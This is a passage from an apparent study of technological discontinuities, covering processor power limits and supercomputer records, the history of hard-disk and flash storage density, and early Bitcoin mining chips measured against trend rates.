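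Intel's denial and the heat explanation differ little, since a hot chip is a poor product even if the factory can make it. Horowitz and colleagues' figures show why two cores looked like the better choice. In a simple 90-nanometre circuit, raising the voltage to gain a little more speed took about 60 times as much extra energy at 1 volt as at 0.55 volts. Two slower cores can therefore do more work than one fast core on the same power, provided there is work for both.

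Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, measured how much performance buyers got for their money. They linked three generations of SPEC benchmarks, which are tests based on real applications, and matched the scores to processor prices. Some of the tests time a single task, while others count how many tasks the machine completes in a given time. Only the second kind fully reflects the benefit of extra cores. The table shows yearly growth in performance per dollar after inflation, converted from their logarithmic rates to ordinary ones.

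| Type of work | 2000–05 | 2005–15 | 2015–22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One task, whole numbers | 29% | 15% | 6% |
| Many tasks, whole numbers | 80% | 29% | 12% |
| One task, floating point | 43% | 21% | −13% |
| Many tasks, floating point | 82% | 27% | 10% |

For work with whole numbers, these rates compound to a 530-fold gain between 2000 and 2022 for someone with many tasks to run, but only a 22-fold gain for someone waiting for one task to finish. The 6% in the top row is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Coyle and Hampton suggest that pandemic shortages and demand from AI may have contributed to the price rise behind the −13%.

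They conclude that the fall in the cost of computing has slowed only since the mid-2010s. Their data on raw throughput fit this conclusion, since throughput kept growing at its old pace until about 2015, but single-task speed slowed around 2005. Their price data fit less well, because performance per dollar grew much more slowly after 2005 on all four tests. They chose 2005 and 2015 as breakpoints in advance, so the regression can't date the slowdown precisely, and the benchmarks come mostly from servers. Even so, the gap between single-task speed and throughput is too large for these problems to explain.

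### Why extra transistors don't all become speed

A chip with twice as many transistors may not be able to run them all. If voltage and clock frequency stay the same, running every transistor would raise power per area 1.4-fold in a generation. If the cooling can't remove any more heat per square millimetre, only about 70% of the transistors can switch at full rate after one generation, and about half after two. If the designer also raises the clock 1.4-fold each generation, the share after two generations is about a quarter. Engineers call the unpowered area dark silicon. However the designer divides the power between clock speed and active area, total switching rises only 1.4-fold per generation, compared with 2.7-fold under Dennard's rule.

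This is somewhat pessimistic, because small cuts in voltage were still possible. In 2006 Dennard and colleagues projected that two generations of shrinking, from 65 to 32 nanometres, could put four times as many processors on a chip for the same total power, with each running about 32% faster. Throughput would rise 5.3-fold, compared with about twofold at fixed voltage and 7.5-fold under the old rule. This gain depended on manufacturers making transistors with much more uniform thresholds. Designers can also use the extra area for memory, which switches less often than logic, or for specialised circuits that do one job with little energy and stay off otherwise. Makers of Bitcoin and AI chips took this specialisation much further.

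Waiting for data also limits performance. Suppose a program spends half its time calculating and half waiting for data from memory. A processor that calculates twice as fast would run the program only 1.33 times as fast, and even an infinitely fast one would only double the program's speed. Shrinking a chip doesn't shorten all the waits. Dennard and colleagues pointed out in 1974 that a thinner wire has more resistance, so a signal takes as long to cross the shrunken wire as it took to cross the original, even though the transistors at each end get faster.

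The effect appears in supercomputers. The TOP500 project ranks the world's fastest machines twice a year by their speed on Linpack, a benchmark that solves a large set of linear equations. A companion test, HPCG, is closer to the data-heavy patterns of many real applications. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) reports that the top-ranked machine reaches 2.198 exaflop/s on Linpack (an exaflop is a billion billion floating-point operations) but 0.022 on HPCG, or 1% as much. El Capitan, an American machine, is about four times as fast as Japan's Fugaku on Linpack but only 9% faster on HPCG, so a user whose program resembles HPCG would hardly notice the difference.

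The last limit applies to work that has to happen in order. In 1967 Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, considered how much several processors could speed up one program. If a fraction s of the work must run in sequence and the rest divides evenly among n cores, the gain is:

speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s) / n)

A program that needs 100 seconds on one core might spend 10 of them on steps that can't be divided. With two cores, the other 90 seconds become 45, and the program takes 55. The table continues the example. Its last column shows how much work gets done in 100 seconds if the user enlarges the divisible part of the problem to keep every core busy, as the computer scientist John Gustafson proposed.

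| Cores | Time for the same problem (seconds) | Speed-up | Work in 100 seconds on a larger problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 55 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 32.5 | 3.1 | 3.7 |
| 8 | 21.3 | 4.7 | 7.3 |
| 16 | 15.6 | 6.4 | 14.5 |
| 32 | 12.8 | 7.8 | 28.9 |
| Unlimited | 10 | 10 | no limit |

Doubling the number of cores five times makes this program less than eight times as fast, and the fifth doubling adds only 22% to its speed. Users get nearly the full benefit of more cores if they can use them on a bigger problem. A climate scientist, for example, can divide the atmosphere into smaller cells, but someone waiting for one document to open only needs that document.

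### The Earth Simulator

The Earth Simulator began operating in Yokohama in March 2002, modelling the global climate and the solid earth. In June it topped the TOP500 list at 35.86 teraflop/s (trillion floating-point operations per second), almost five times the score of IBM's ASCI White, which had led the previous three lists. TOP500's *No. 1 system from June 2002 to June 2004* calls a leap of this size unparalleled in the history of the list. eWeek reported that the Earth Simulator matched the next 12 machines combined. It stayed first for five consecutive lists, until a prototype of IBM's Blue Gene/L beat it in September 2004.

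The machine's 5,120 processors filled 320 cabinets, and its building had a floor space of 50 by 65 metres, according to JAMA, Japan's association of car manufacturers. The project cost 60 billion yen, around half a billion dollars at the exchange rates of the time. Sources differ on its power consumption. TOP500 (2003) lists 3,200 kilowatts, but TOP500's page on the system lists 20 kilowatts per cabinet, which would total 6,400. The second figure is exactly double the first, so one of them may be a mistake.

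The Earth Simulator was a little over one year ahead of the trend, judging by the growth in the TOP500 list's combined speed. According to eWeek, matching the Earth Simulator three years earlier would have taken all 500 machines on the list. In June 2002 the 500 had a combined speed of 222 teraflop/s, according to KurzweilAI's *TOP500 List of World’s Fastest Supercomputers Released* (2002). That is growth of about 84% a year, or 73% without the Earth Simulator. At those rates, a fivefold gain like the Earth Simulator's over ASCI White takes 2.6 to 2.9 years, but only about a year and a half had passed since ASCI White first took the lead.

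This is far below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold, which would have required a several-hundredfold gain. The total for 500 machines is an imperfect guide to the trend at the top of the list, but even without deducting elapsed time, the lead is less than three years. The lead lasted longer than its size would suggest because rivals fell behind the trend. A year later, the second-placed machine, ASCI Q at Los Alamos, had reached only 13.88 teraflop/s.

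The June 2002 list, which Parallel.ru reproduces, makes it possible to divide the fivefold gain into parts.

| | ASCI White | Earth Simulator | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processors | 8,192 | 5,120 | 0.63 |
| Peak speed per processor (gigaflop/s) | 1.5 | 8 | 5.3 |
| Share of peak speed reached on Linpack | 59% | 88% | 1.5 |
| Linpack score (teraflop/s) | 7.2 | 35.9 | 5.0 |

The Earth Simulator had fewer processors than ASCI White, so its lead came from what each processor could do and how fully the machine used it. NEC built it from vector processors, which apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers. This suits climate models, because they repeat the same equations for every cell of the atmosphere. Smaller transistors can't account for much of the difference, because ASCI White dates from 2000, and at Burg and Ausubel's rate of one doubling every 33 months, two years would have allowed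 only 1.7 times as many transistors in the same area.

The budget determined how large the Earth Simulator would be. At the same efficiency, about 129 of its 640 nodes (groups of eight processors) would have equalled ASCI White. NEC's design could therefore have matched the old record with an eighth as many processors as ASCI White, and the budget paid for a machine five times that size. TOP500 doesn't record prices, so it is hard to say whether the Earth Simulator delivered more speed per yen than an IBM machine would have.

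The Earth Simulator's design advantage also shrank quickly. On the June 2003 list, a cluster of ordinary Intel processors at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory had a peak of 4.8 gigaflop/s per processor, compared with the Earth Simulator's 8. The cluster narrowly beat ASCI White with just over a quarter as many processors.

### Who benefits from a density gain

Later changes at the top of the list have been smaller than the one in 2002. Frontier, the American machine that took the record from Fugaku in 2022, now scores about three times as high as Fugaku, although its owners have improved its score since then. LineShine, a Chinese machine, took first place from El Capitan in June 2026 with a score only 21% higher. El Capitan had led since November 2024, so LineShine arrived about a year behind the long-run trend. El Capitan remains more than twice as fast on a benchmark that allows less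 precise number formats. TOP500 (2026) reported no change in the top ten in November 2026 and only 27 new systems on the whole list, the fewest ever.

Over the 24 years from the Earth Simulator to LineShine, the record still rose about 61,000-fold, or 58% a year. Most of the increase came from using more processors. LineShine has 13.8 million cores, about 2,700 times as many as the Earth Simulator had processors, and each does about 23 times as much on Linpack, a gain of only 14% a year. Such a machine would be impossible to power without better energy efficiency. LineShine does 52 gigaflop/s per watt, at least 4,600 times as much as the Earth Simulator, and still draws 42 megawatts.

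Linpack is unusually well suited to all those cores, because the machine's owner may choose the size of the problem. The Earth Simulator set its record on about 1.08 million equations and ASCI White on about 518,000. Linpack's arithmetic also keeps the processors busier than many real programs do.

A gain in transistor density therefore reaches users in full only if three conditions hold. The energy per operation must fall as fast as the number of operations per square millimetre rises; otherwise part of the chip has to slow down or stay off. Memory and wiring must deliver data at the new pace. And the job must either divide among many cores or be worth enlarging until it does. Before about 2004, falling voltages cut the energy per operation fast enough, and rising clock speeds helped even programs that could use only one core. Since then, most of the gain has gone to people with a lot of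 similar arithmetic to do, while a single task that runs in sequence has gained much less.

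## Disk drives and flash memory

Disk drives provide a long and detailed record of one storage technology replacing another, though they do no calculating. According to *The 2014 Magnetism Roadmap* (Stamps, Breitkreutz et al., 2014), the first disk drive, IBM's RAMAC of 1956, held 4.4 megabytes on 50 disks, each two feet across. That is an areal density of about 2,000 bits per square inch. The densest drives of 2025 held about 2.1 trillion bits per square inch, roughly a billion times as many. New technologies changed the rate of growth at least twice, but none produced a clear jump in areal density. The biggest leap for users was a drop in waiting time when flash memory began to replace disks.

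### What limits the size of a magnetic bit

A disk's surface is a thin film of tiny magnetic grains, and a bit is a patch of grains magnetised in the same direction. To write, the drive sends a current through a coil in its head, and the coil's magnetic field flips the grains underneath. Early drives used the same coil to read. As the disk moved past, its changing field induced a small voltage in the coil.

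If engineers halve every dimension of a magnetic recording system, they get twice as many bits per inch of track and twice as many tracks per inch, so areal density quadruples. Thompson and Best explain in *The future of magnetic data storage technology* that this also makes the signal harder to detect. The voltage in the reading coil falls, and because data arrive twice as fast, the drive needs faster electronics, which pick up more noise.

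Heat is a more basic problem. Halving every dimension cuts the volume of a grain to an eighth, along with the energy that keeps it magnetised in one direction. The random motion of heat can then flip it. The standard estimate is:

average time before a grain flips ≈ 1 nanosecond × e^(KV / kT)

K is the energy per unit volume that resists flipping a grain's magnetization, V is the grain's volume, k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. When KV is 40 times kT, a grain holds its magnetization for about seven years on average. A grain with half the volume holds it for about half a second. Real disks need a ratio well above 40 because grains vary in size and the smallest flip first.

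Engineers could keep the grains large and use fewer of them for each bit, but the edges of the bit then become ragged and noisy. The signal-to-noise ratio in decibels is about 10 × log₁₀(N) for N grains, according to *Impact of intergrain spin transfer torques due to huge thermal gradients* (2017), so going from 100 grains to 10 lowers the ratio by 10 decibels. They could also choose a material with a higher K, but writing to it takes a stronger field, and the strength of the field the head can produce is limited. Engineers call these three conflicting demands (a clear signal, stability against heat and a writable material) the recording trilemma.

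Predictions of the limits on disk density have a poor record. Thompson and Best cite three earlier papers that put the maximum at 2, 7 and 130 million bits per square inch. When Thompson and Best wrote, drives had already reached nearly a hundred times the highest of these figures.

### Areal density since 1956

The table shows how each new technology changed the growth rate. The rates up to 1997 come from the Computer History Museum's *HDD areal density reaches 1 terabit/sq in*. The annual doubling after 1997 comes from Grochowski and Halem (2003), *Technological impact of magnetic hard disk drives on storage systems*, which draws on IBM's products. The last pre-HAMR rate comes from Lauhoff and Shahidi (2026), *Data Storage Trends*. The densities in the first three rows are compounded from the museum's rates, so they could be off by a factor of two or three.

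| Technology | On sale | Limit it eased | Bits per square inch at the time | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thin-film inductive heads | about 1980 | Size of the head | 6 million | 25% | 25% |
| Magnetoresistive heads | 1991 | Weak signal | 70 million | 25% | 60% |
| Giant-magnetoresistive heads | 1997 | Weak signal | 1 billion | 60% | 100% |
| Perpendicular recording | 2005 | Heat stability and write field | just over 100 billion | falling from 100% | about 40%, until about 2010 |
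| Heat-assisted recording (HAMR) | 2024–25 | Write field | about 2 trillion | 8.5% | too early to say |

Manufacturers originally made heads by winding wire around small blocks of magnetic material. For thin-film heads, they instead deposited the coil and magnetic parts in layers and shaped them by photolithography, as chipmakers do. This let the heads keep shrinking. Thin-film heads produced no jump, and growth stayed at 25% a year.

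A magnetoresistive head reads data with a strip of material whose electrical resistance changes in a magnetic field. The drive measures that resistance instead of a voltage induced by the disk's motion, and the signal weakens less as bits shrink. A giant-magnetoresistive head uses a stack of very thin magnetic and non-magnetic layers, whose resistance changes much more. Both kinds still use a coil for writing.

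### The fast growth of the 1990s

Growth rose to 60% a year after the first of these heads and to 100% after the second. A simple sum suggests that no jump came with them. The museum has density rising from 2,000 bits per square inch in 1956 to 780,000 in 1971. Twenty years at 25%, six at 60% and six at 100% would bring that to 73 billion in 2003. Grochowski and Halem put the total gain by then at about 35 million-fold, which makes 70 billion. The growth rates therefore account for the whole increase, although the match is partly luck because the rates are rounded. (Some popular accounts, such as one by Tom's Hardware, have growth of 25% a year from 1956 until the early 1990s. The same sum would then give only 5 billion.)

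Thompson and Best describe a sharp change of slope in 1991 rather than a step, although an average rate can hide a jump within its period. Even a doubling in one year equals only about three years of progress at 25% a year, which puts density two years ahead of that rate. Compounding put disks about 19 years ahead of the pre-1991 trend by 2003, without any single year that AI Impacts would count as a jump.

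Thompson and Best attribute the 1990s rate to stronger competition as well as the new heads, because independent suppliers had begun selling heads, disks and electronics to anyone who wanted to build drives. Small drives, which had shorter design cycles, took over the technical lead at about the same time. Thompson and Best, who wrote in IBM's journal, add that IBM chose to compete mainly through technology, and that the industry might have moved more slowly if it hadn't. If so, the 1990s rate depended partly on one company's strategy, and a forecaster who attributed it to the heads alone would have expected it to last too long.

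The second acceleration surprised even specialists. In an article written while growth was still 60% a year, Grochowski considered a product with 11.6 billion bits per square inch "very probable" by 2001. In 2001, IBM was selling drives with 25.7 billion. These drives used a new disk coating with two magnetic layers coupled in opposite directions, which made the bits more stable. Park and Magee ranked patents for giant magnetoresistance sensors near the top for breaks in knowledge. This break in knowledge coincided with a visible change in performance, but the change was in the growth rate.

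Buyers got most of the benefit of rising density. If a drive's price stays the same while its density grows 60% a year, the price per megabyte falls 37% a year. At 100% growth, it falls 50%. Grochowski and Halem found that disk prices closely followed these two rates. The floor space needed for a terabyte also shrank roughly in step with areal density, by a factor of more than ten million in 45 years.

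### Perpendicular recording and the slowdown

In longitudinal recording, the older method, the grains' magnetisation lies flat along the track, while in perpendicular recording it points up or down through the film. Perpendicular recording allows a thicker film, which gives each grain more volume for the same area of disk. The head can also produce a stronger field, so the maker can use a material with a higher K.

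Engineers had known about perpendicular recording for decades. Thompson and Best report that enthusiasts had spent "millions of dollars and billions of yen" on it and produced little except papers and doctoral theses. At the densities reached around the year 2000, some 10 billion bits per square inch, it was no better than the existing method, longitudinal recording. Density was doubling every 18 months, so a company that stopped to learn a new method would have fallen fatally behind. Switching made sense only when longitudinal recording reached its density limit, which Thompson and Best expected at 100 to 200 billion bits per square inch.

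The switch came close to that point, with perpendicular drives taking density past 100 billion bits per square inch in 2005, according to StorageNewsletter's *History (2005): Perpendicular Magnetic Recording Arrives* (2018). Density had been 70 billion in 2003 and would have reached 280 billion by 2005 at the pace of the late 1990s, so growth had slowed before the switch. It then settled at about 40% a year. Density reached 500 billion in 2010 and 744 billion in 2011, according to Tom's Hardware and Advanced Television's *Hard drive densities doubling by 2016*. Perpendicular recording kept density growing after the old method had reached its limit, but it didn't bring a jump or restore the earlier pace. It did exceed the forecasts. Thompson and Best thought it might extend the limit two- to fourfold, and it passed a trillion bits per square inch in 2014.

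Growth then slowed much further. Advanced Television reported an IHS forecast of 1,800 billion bits per square inch by 2016, or 19% growth a year. By Lauhoff and Shahidi's figures, density was about 2,130 billion in 2025, so it had grown about 8% a year since 2011. At that average rate, it would have reached the 2016 forecast around 2022. The fourteen years after 2011 brought only about three years' worth of progress at the earlier 40% rate, which left disks about 11 years behind their old trend by 2025. That gap exceeds AI Impacts' ten-year threshold, but the threshold is for jumps ahead of the trend.

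Physics explains much of this. Heat first had a noticeable effect at about 35 billion bits per square inch, when grains were just under 10 nanometres wide. Stamps and colleagues say that manufacturers then raised density 20-fold without making the grains any smaller. The manufacturers used more uniform grains, better heads and fewer grains per bit, down from thousands in early drives to about 20. Most of these gains could not be repeated, and the head already flew only one or two nanometres above the disk.

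Butler and colleagues observed in 2013, two or three years after the slowdown began, that consumers were buying fewer disks because flash had taken over in laptops. They judged the 30-year run of exponential growth in capacity per dollar "almost certainly over", and the slowdown has continued since.

### Heat-assisted recording

Heat-assisted magnetic recording, or HAMR, heats the disk to write each bit and lets it cool to store it. The disk has a coating, usually an iron-platinum alloy, with such a high K that an ordinary head can't write to it at room temperature. A laser in the head warms a spot less than 50 nanometres wide to 400 or 500 °C. A normal lens can't focus light that tightly, so a tiny metal antenna concentrates it. The heat makes the spot easy to magnetise, the head writes the bit, and the material cools and becomes stable again in about a nanosecond. Grains of this alloy could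 be as small as three or four nanometres, which Stamps and colleagues think would allow about 5 trillion bits per square inch.

The disk manufacturer Seagate demonstrated HAMR at 250 billion bits per square inch in 2009, about half of what perpendicular recording could do by then. In 2012 Seagate reached a trillion bits per square inch with HAMR, more than any conventional recording had achieved. Industry experts in 2014 predicted products between 2016 and 2020. In January 2024 Seagate launched its first HAMR product line and promised volume shipments that quarter, in a press release reposted by TechPowerUp. But David Rosenthal, in DSHR's Blog's *Library of Congress Storage Architecture Meeting 2026* (2026), says the drives have shipped in quantity only since early 2025. *Mass Capacity Storage in an AI Era* (Trantham, 2026), a Seagate presentation from March 2026, claims more than 15 months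 of volume shipments, which gives nearly the same date. HAMR therefore reached volume shipments about 16 years after the 2009 demonstration and 13 years after the one that beat conventional recording.

HAMR didn't produce a jump in disk density, although, like the first transatlantic aeroplanes, it improved for years before it came into use. Its first drives held about 3 terabytes per disk, while Seagate's 24-terabyte drive without HAMR held 2.4 terabytes per disk. That 25% gain is less than three years of progress at 8.5% a year, even without deducting the time between the two products. Rosenthal noted on DSHR's Blog (2025) that disk density was still growing 8% a year in data that included a 32-terabyte HAMR drive.

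The second generation has moved faster. In 2026 Seagate began shipping 44-terabyte drives with ten disks to two large cloud companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Seagate begins shipping 44TB hard drives with HAMR tech to data centers*. heise online's *Seagate Mozaic 4+* attributes the 4.4 terabytes per disk to shingled recording, in which each track partly overlaps the last, and gives 4 terabytes without it. Tom's Hardware believes the drives don't use shingling. Going from 2.4 to 4 terabytes per disk took roughly three years, when it would have taken about six at 8.5% a year.

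Competing drives are close behind in capacity. StorageReview's *WD Maps Out 100TB HDD Roadmap and Performance Breakthroughs for AI Storage* (2026) reports that customers were testing a 40-terabyte shingled drive without HAMR from WD, formerly Western Digital, in early 2026, and that WD planned volume production for the second half of the year. A buyer choosing between this drive and the HAMR drive would see a 10% difference in capacity.

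Hard drive capacity is more likely to start growing at a different rate than to jump suddenly. *AI Driven Mass Storage Evolution* (El Batal and Prohofsky, 2025) reports a laboratory demonstration of 6.5 terabytes per disk, so Seagate has room to improve its products. Seagate plans drives of more than 80 terabytes for 2031, according to Tom's Hardware's *High capacity HDD roadmap*. That would mean growth of about 13% a year from 2026. WD expects 100 terabytes by 2029. HAMR's history is a reason to doubt both dates.

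### Flash memory builds upwards

Flash memory stores a bit as electric charge on an insulated part of a transistor. The charge changes the voltage at which the transistor turns on, so the chip can read the bit without moving parts. Until the early 2010s, manufacturers made the cells in a single flat layer and raised density by shrinking them. Smaller cells hold fewer electrons, so losing a few can corrupt the data. They also sit closer together, so the charge in one disturbs the reading of its neighbours. By the time cells were less than 20 nanometres wide, further shrinking made the memory less reliable and saved little money.

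Samsung began selling chips with 24 stacked layers in 2013. Stacking allowed manufacturers to make the cells larger again, because they could increase density by adding layers instead of shrinking cells. The larger cells used up much of the gain. If each cell is made four times as wide in both directions, it covers 16 times the area, so it takes 16 layers just to match the density of a flat chip with the original cells. A chip with 24 layers is then only 1.5 times as dense as the flat one.

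Lauhoff and Shahidi's density figures fit this pattern. They put the densest flash product of 2025 at about 18,600 billion bits per square inch, after growth of 31% a year since 2012. That implies about 560 billion in 2012, when the chips were still flat. By late 2024 SK hynix was producing chips with 321 layers. If the densest chip of 2025 had about 300, each layer held about 60 billion bits per square inch, a ninth of the density of the flat chips. The difference in cell size is larger than this, because the newer chips store more bits in each cell.

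Flash density stayed on trend when stacked chips arrived. Rosenthal reads the same series as steady growth of about 30% a year since 2010, three years before stacking, and Fontana, Decad and Biskeborn, in *Moore's Law Scaling Realities for Storage Components*, found growth of 33% a year with no slowing. At that rate, the 1.5-fold gain in the example would take only a year and a half. Stacking replaced one source of growth with another and allowed flash to overtake disks. At the average rates, flash passed disks in bits per square inch around 2013 or 2014, and by 2025 it was almost nine times as dense.

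Prices moved less than density. Fontana and colleagues give the relationship between them when the cost of making a square inch stays constant:

yearly fall in cost per bit = growth in density / (1 + growth in density)

If the price of a square inch of flash stayed constant, density growth of 31% a year should cut the price per terabyte by 24% a year. Lauhoff and Shahidi found that it fell by 17% a year between 2012 and 2025, which implies that the price per square inch rose about 9% a year. One would expect this rise, because extra layers need extra manufacturing steps. For disks, the price per terabyte fell 13% a year, faster than density alone would explain. The comparison is loose because the prices are averages over everything sold, while the densities are those of the best product.

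At these rates, flash would have cost about eight or nine times as much per terabyte as disk in 2012. In 2025 it cost four or five times as much, at around $70 compared with $15 for disk. Rosenthal describes the change in relative prices since 2010 as very gradual, so there is no sign of a jump in 2013. He also warns that demand from AI has since pushed up the prices of both.

### Capacity and waiting time

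Before a disk drive can read or write data, its arm must move the head to the right track, and then the disk must turn until the right part of the track reaches the head, which takes half a turn on average. Half a turn took 8.3 milliseconds in the large drives of the 1970s, which spun at 3,600 revolutions per minute, and 2 milliseconds in the fastest drives around 2000, which spun at 15,000. That is a fourfold gain in about 30 years, or 5% a year. The 44-terabyte drives of 2026 probably spin at 7,200 revolutions per minute, according to Tom's Hardware, so half a turn would take 4.2 milliseconds, about half as long as in the 1970s.

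Higher areal density did help disks respond a little faster. Grochowski and Halem report that the power a disk loses to air friction rises with diameter^4.6 × speed^2.8. Spinning a 14-inch disk at 15,000 revolutions per minute would take about 54 times as much power as at 3,600. Higher density let manufacturers use disks of less than three inches, which could spin that fast and still hold more data. They could also add fast memory chips to hold recently used data. With these, Grochowski and Halem's model has disk requests per second growing about 25% a year after 1990, but a request for data outside that memory still had to wait for the disk to turn.

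Reading a whole disk has become much slower. According to Trantham, a bit measures 803 by 80 nanometres at 10 billion bits per square inch, and 51 by 13 at a trillion. Density rose 100-fold, but the bits became only six times shorter along the track, so one turn of the disk reads six times as much data. The tracks became 16 times narrower, so a full read takes 16 times as long at the same rotation speed. *Hard Drive Directions* (Anderson, 2009), a Seagate presentation, shows the same imbalance, with density growing 40% a year and transfer rates 20%. At 250 megabytes a second, reading a full 44-terabyte drive takes about two days.

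Flash memory has no moving parts, and a typical read takes about 0.1 milliseconds, compared with about 10 milliseconds for an ordinary disk. Disk rotation improved by 5% a year, and at that rate a hundredfold gain would take more than 90 years. Even if flash were only 20 times as fast as the best disks, it would be about 60 years ahead, minus the few years between the two purchases. That is still well above AI Impacts' threshold, although computers already had faster memory for small amounts of data. Whole programs sped up by less because they also spend time calculating.

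The timing of this leap depended on price and had little to do with stacked chips. Flash was fast long before most people could afford enough of it. In 2003 Grochowski and Halem thought cost made large storage systems unlikely to move from disks to flash. According to Butler and colleagues, most of the laptops that particle physicists bought already used flash by 2013, when the first stacked chips went on sale. Each buyer saw a sudden improvement after switching, but the price had fallen gradually for years. Data centres with huge amounts of rarely used data have had less reason to switch. In 2025 manufacturers still shipped about 1,645 exabytes (billion gigabytes) of disk, compared with about 1,000 of flash.

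## Bitcoin mining chips, 2009–2026

Computers that mine the digital currency Bitcoin have all done the same calculation since 2009. The work can be split among any number of chips and is measured in a single unit, the hash, so hardware improvements translate almost fully into better mining performance. The first chips built only for mining arrived in early 2013 and did about 30 times as much work per dollar as the machines they replaced, even though their transistors were several generations out of date.

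### The mining task

Bitcoin has no central bank. Its users keep a shared record of payments, and about every ten minutes one computer adds a block of new ones. To win that right, a miner takes a short summary of the block, adds an arbitrary number called a nonce, and puts the result through a function called SHA-256 twice. The output is a hash, a 256-bit number that looks random. If the hash is below a target, the miner publishes the block and receives new coins. If not, the miner changes the nonce and tries again, because nobody knows a better method than guessing. Taylor (2017), in *The Evolution of Bitcoin Hardware*, gives the rule:

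target = 65,535 × 2^208 / difficulty

Bitcoin's software resets the mining difficulty roughly every two weeks. Finding a block takes, on average, about 4.3 billion hashes multiplied by the difficulty. At the original difficulty of 1, about seven million hashes a second were enough to find a block every ten minutes. By late July 2026 the difficulty was about 126 trillion, according to ChinaTechNews' *Bitcoin mining capitulation* (2026), so each block took an average of about 5 × 10^23 hashes.

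Each try is independent of the others, so mining avoids most of the limits that hold back ordinary programs. *ASIC Clouds* (Magaki, Khazraee and colleagues, 2016) notes that mining chips need no communication with each other and almost no memory, because they reuse the same input for billions of hashes. In Amdahl's formula, the share of the work that must run in sequence is practically zero. Each hash takes two passes of 64 sequential rounds of arithmetic, but no miner is waiting for a particular hash, so a thousand slow circuits are as good as one that is a thousand times as fast.

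Power is the main limit that remains. Large parts of an ordinary processor sit idle at any moment, whereas about half the logic in a mining chip switches in every cycle. Magaki and colleagues designed a mining circuit for a 28-nanometre process and found that at 1 volt it would produce 2 watts per square millimetre, too much to cool economically. The best designs ran below 0.6 volts. Going from 1 volt to 0.6 cuts the energy per switch by 64%. The chip runs more slowly, but the miner can compensate with more silicon.

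### From processors to purpose-built chips

The first miners used the processors in their own computers. In September and October 2010, programmers released mining software for graphics chips, which have many small cores that do the same arithmetic in parallel. This was a case of hardware overhang, since the chips were already on sale and only lacked mining software.

Field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs) followed in June 2011. An FPGA is a chip whose circuits the owner can rearrange after manufacture. FPGA boards used much less electricity than graphics cards but cost more for the same speed, and Taylor estimates that they took a year or two to break even. An application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC) is a chip whose circuits are fixed at the factory for one job. The first ASICs for mining went into use in January 2013, so FPGA boards had little time to break even.

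The table lists a typical machine of each kind. Most of the figures up to 2016 come from Taylor. The energy figure for processors comes from *The Unreasonable Fundamental Incertitudes Behind Bitcoin Mining* (2013), and the price of the last machine comes from a price list by the Iranian news agency ILNA, *قیمت انواع دستگاه ماینر امروز + جدول*.

| Kind of chip | In use from | Machine | Billion hashes a second | Joules per billion hashes | Price |
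|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processor | 2009 | Six-core Intel i7-990X | 0.033 | about 4,000 | – |
| Graphics chip | 2010 | AMD Radeon 7970 | 0.675 | about 300 | $450 |
| FPGA | 2011 | Four-chip board | 0.86 | 45 | $1,060 |
| ASIC, 110 nm | 2013 | Avalon | 66 | 9 | $1,299 |
| ASIC, 16 nm | 2016 | Antminer S9 | 13,500 | 0.098 | $2,100 |
| Recent ASIC | 2026 | Antminer S23 Hydro | 580,000 | 0.0095 | $14,501 |

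The processor figure is the least certain. *An Analysis of Energy Consumption and Carbon Footprints of Cryptocurrencies* (2022) gives 9,000 joules, while *The cost of Bitcoin mining has never really increased* (Song and Aste, 2020) lists a low-power processor at under 900 joules.

### How far ahead the first ASICs were

Hashes per dollar had hardly improved before 2013. *Modeling and Simulation of the Economics of Mining in the Bitcoin Market* (Cocco and Marchesi, 2016) puts the best graphics card of 2009 at 2.3 million hashes a second per dollar, and the FPGA machines on sale in 2012 at 1.4 to 2.1 million. The Avalon provided 51 million. A flat trend would never have reached that level, so the Avalon's lead can't be expressed as a number of years of progress at mining's earlier rate. A fairer comparison is Nordhaus's rate of 55% a year for computing in general, which the table also applies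 to energy for comparison.

| New machine | Compared with | Gain | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avalon at $1,299, January 2013 | FPGA machine, May 2012 | 31-fold per dollar | 7 |
| Avalon at $1,299, January 2013 | Best graphics card, 2009 | 22-fold per dollar | 4 |
| Avalon at $5,500, March 2013 | FPGA machine, May 2012 | 7-fold per dollar | 4 |
| Avalon, January 2013 | FPGA board, August 2011 | 4.6-fold per joule | 2 |
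| Antminer S5, October 2014 | FPGA machine, May 2012 | 1,700-fold per dollar | 14 |

None of the Avalon's leads reaches AI Impacts' ten-year threshold at this rate. The first lead would just pass it on the slower long-run trend of a tenfold gain every 7.7 years. The energy gain is smaller because FPGAs had already achieved much of the improvement. The first ASICs were far more efficient than graphics cards, which many miners still used. Taylor calculates that a chip from the Chinese company ASICMiner did 40 times as many hashes per joule as the Radeon 7970 graphics card.

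Sellers also kept part of the gain. Avalon charged $1,299 for its first machines, $1,600 for a batch in February and $5,500 for another in March, as the price of a bitcoin climbed. ASICMiner's chips, sold on USB sticks, provided only 4.4 times as much hashing per dollar as the Radeon. Price-performance therefore improved much less for a buyer in March 2013 than the hardware made possible, and buyers got the rest of the gain over the next two years as ASIC makers competed. The 14 years in the last row combine the gains from several generations of chips, and falling coin prices in 2014 may have contributed by making miners less willing to pay.

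Advance orders can distort the date and size of the jump. Cocco and Marchesi list ASICs from the American company Butterfly Labs from December 2012, at one joule per billion hashes. This matches the terms the company offered when it took orders in June 2012, according to Taylor, but it delivered late and its chips drew four to eight times the expected power. On Cocco and Marchesi's figures, efficiency would seem to rise about 50-fold in December 2012 from that of the FPGA machines sold in May 2012, then fall sixfold in April 2013.

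### The network in 2013

The combined hash rate of all miners grew much faster than any chip improved. Song and Aste find that it doubled every 261 days from mid-2011 to early 2013, then every 38 days until early 2015. At the second rate, it would grow almost 800-fold in a year. IEEE Spectrum's *The Bitcoin Arms Race Is On*, written a month after the first ASIC machines began running, suggested that the network might reach 50 times the previous year's level on half the electricity.

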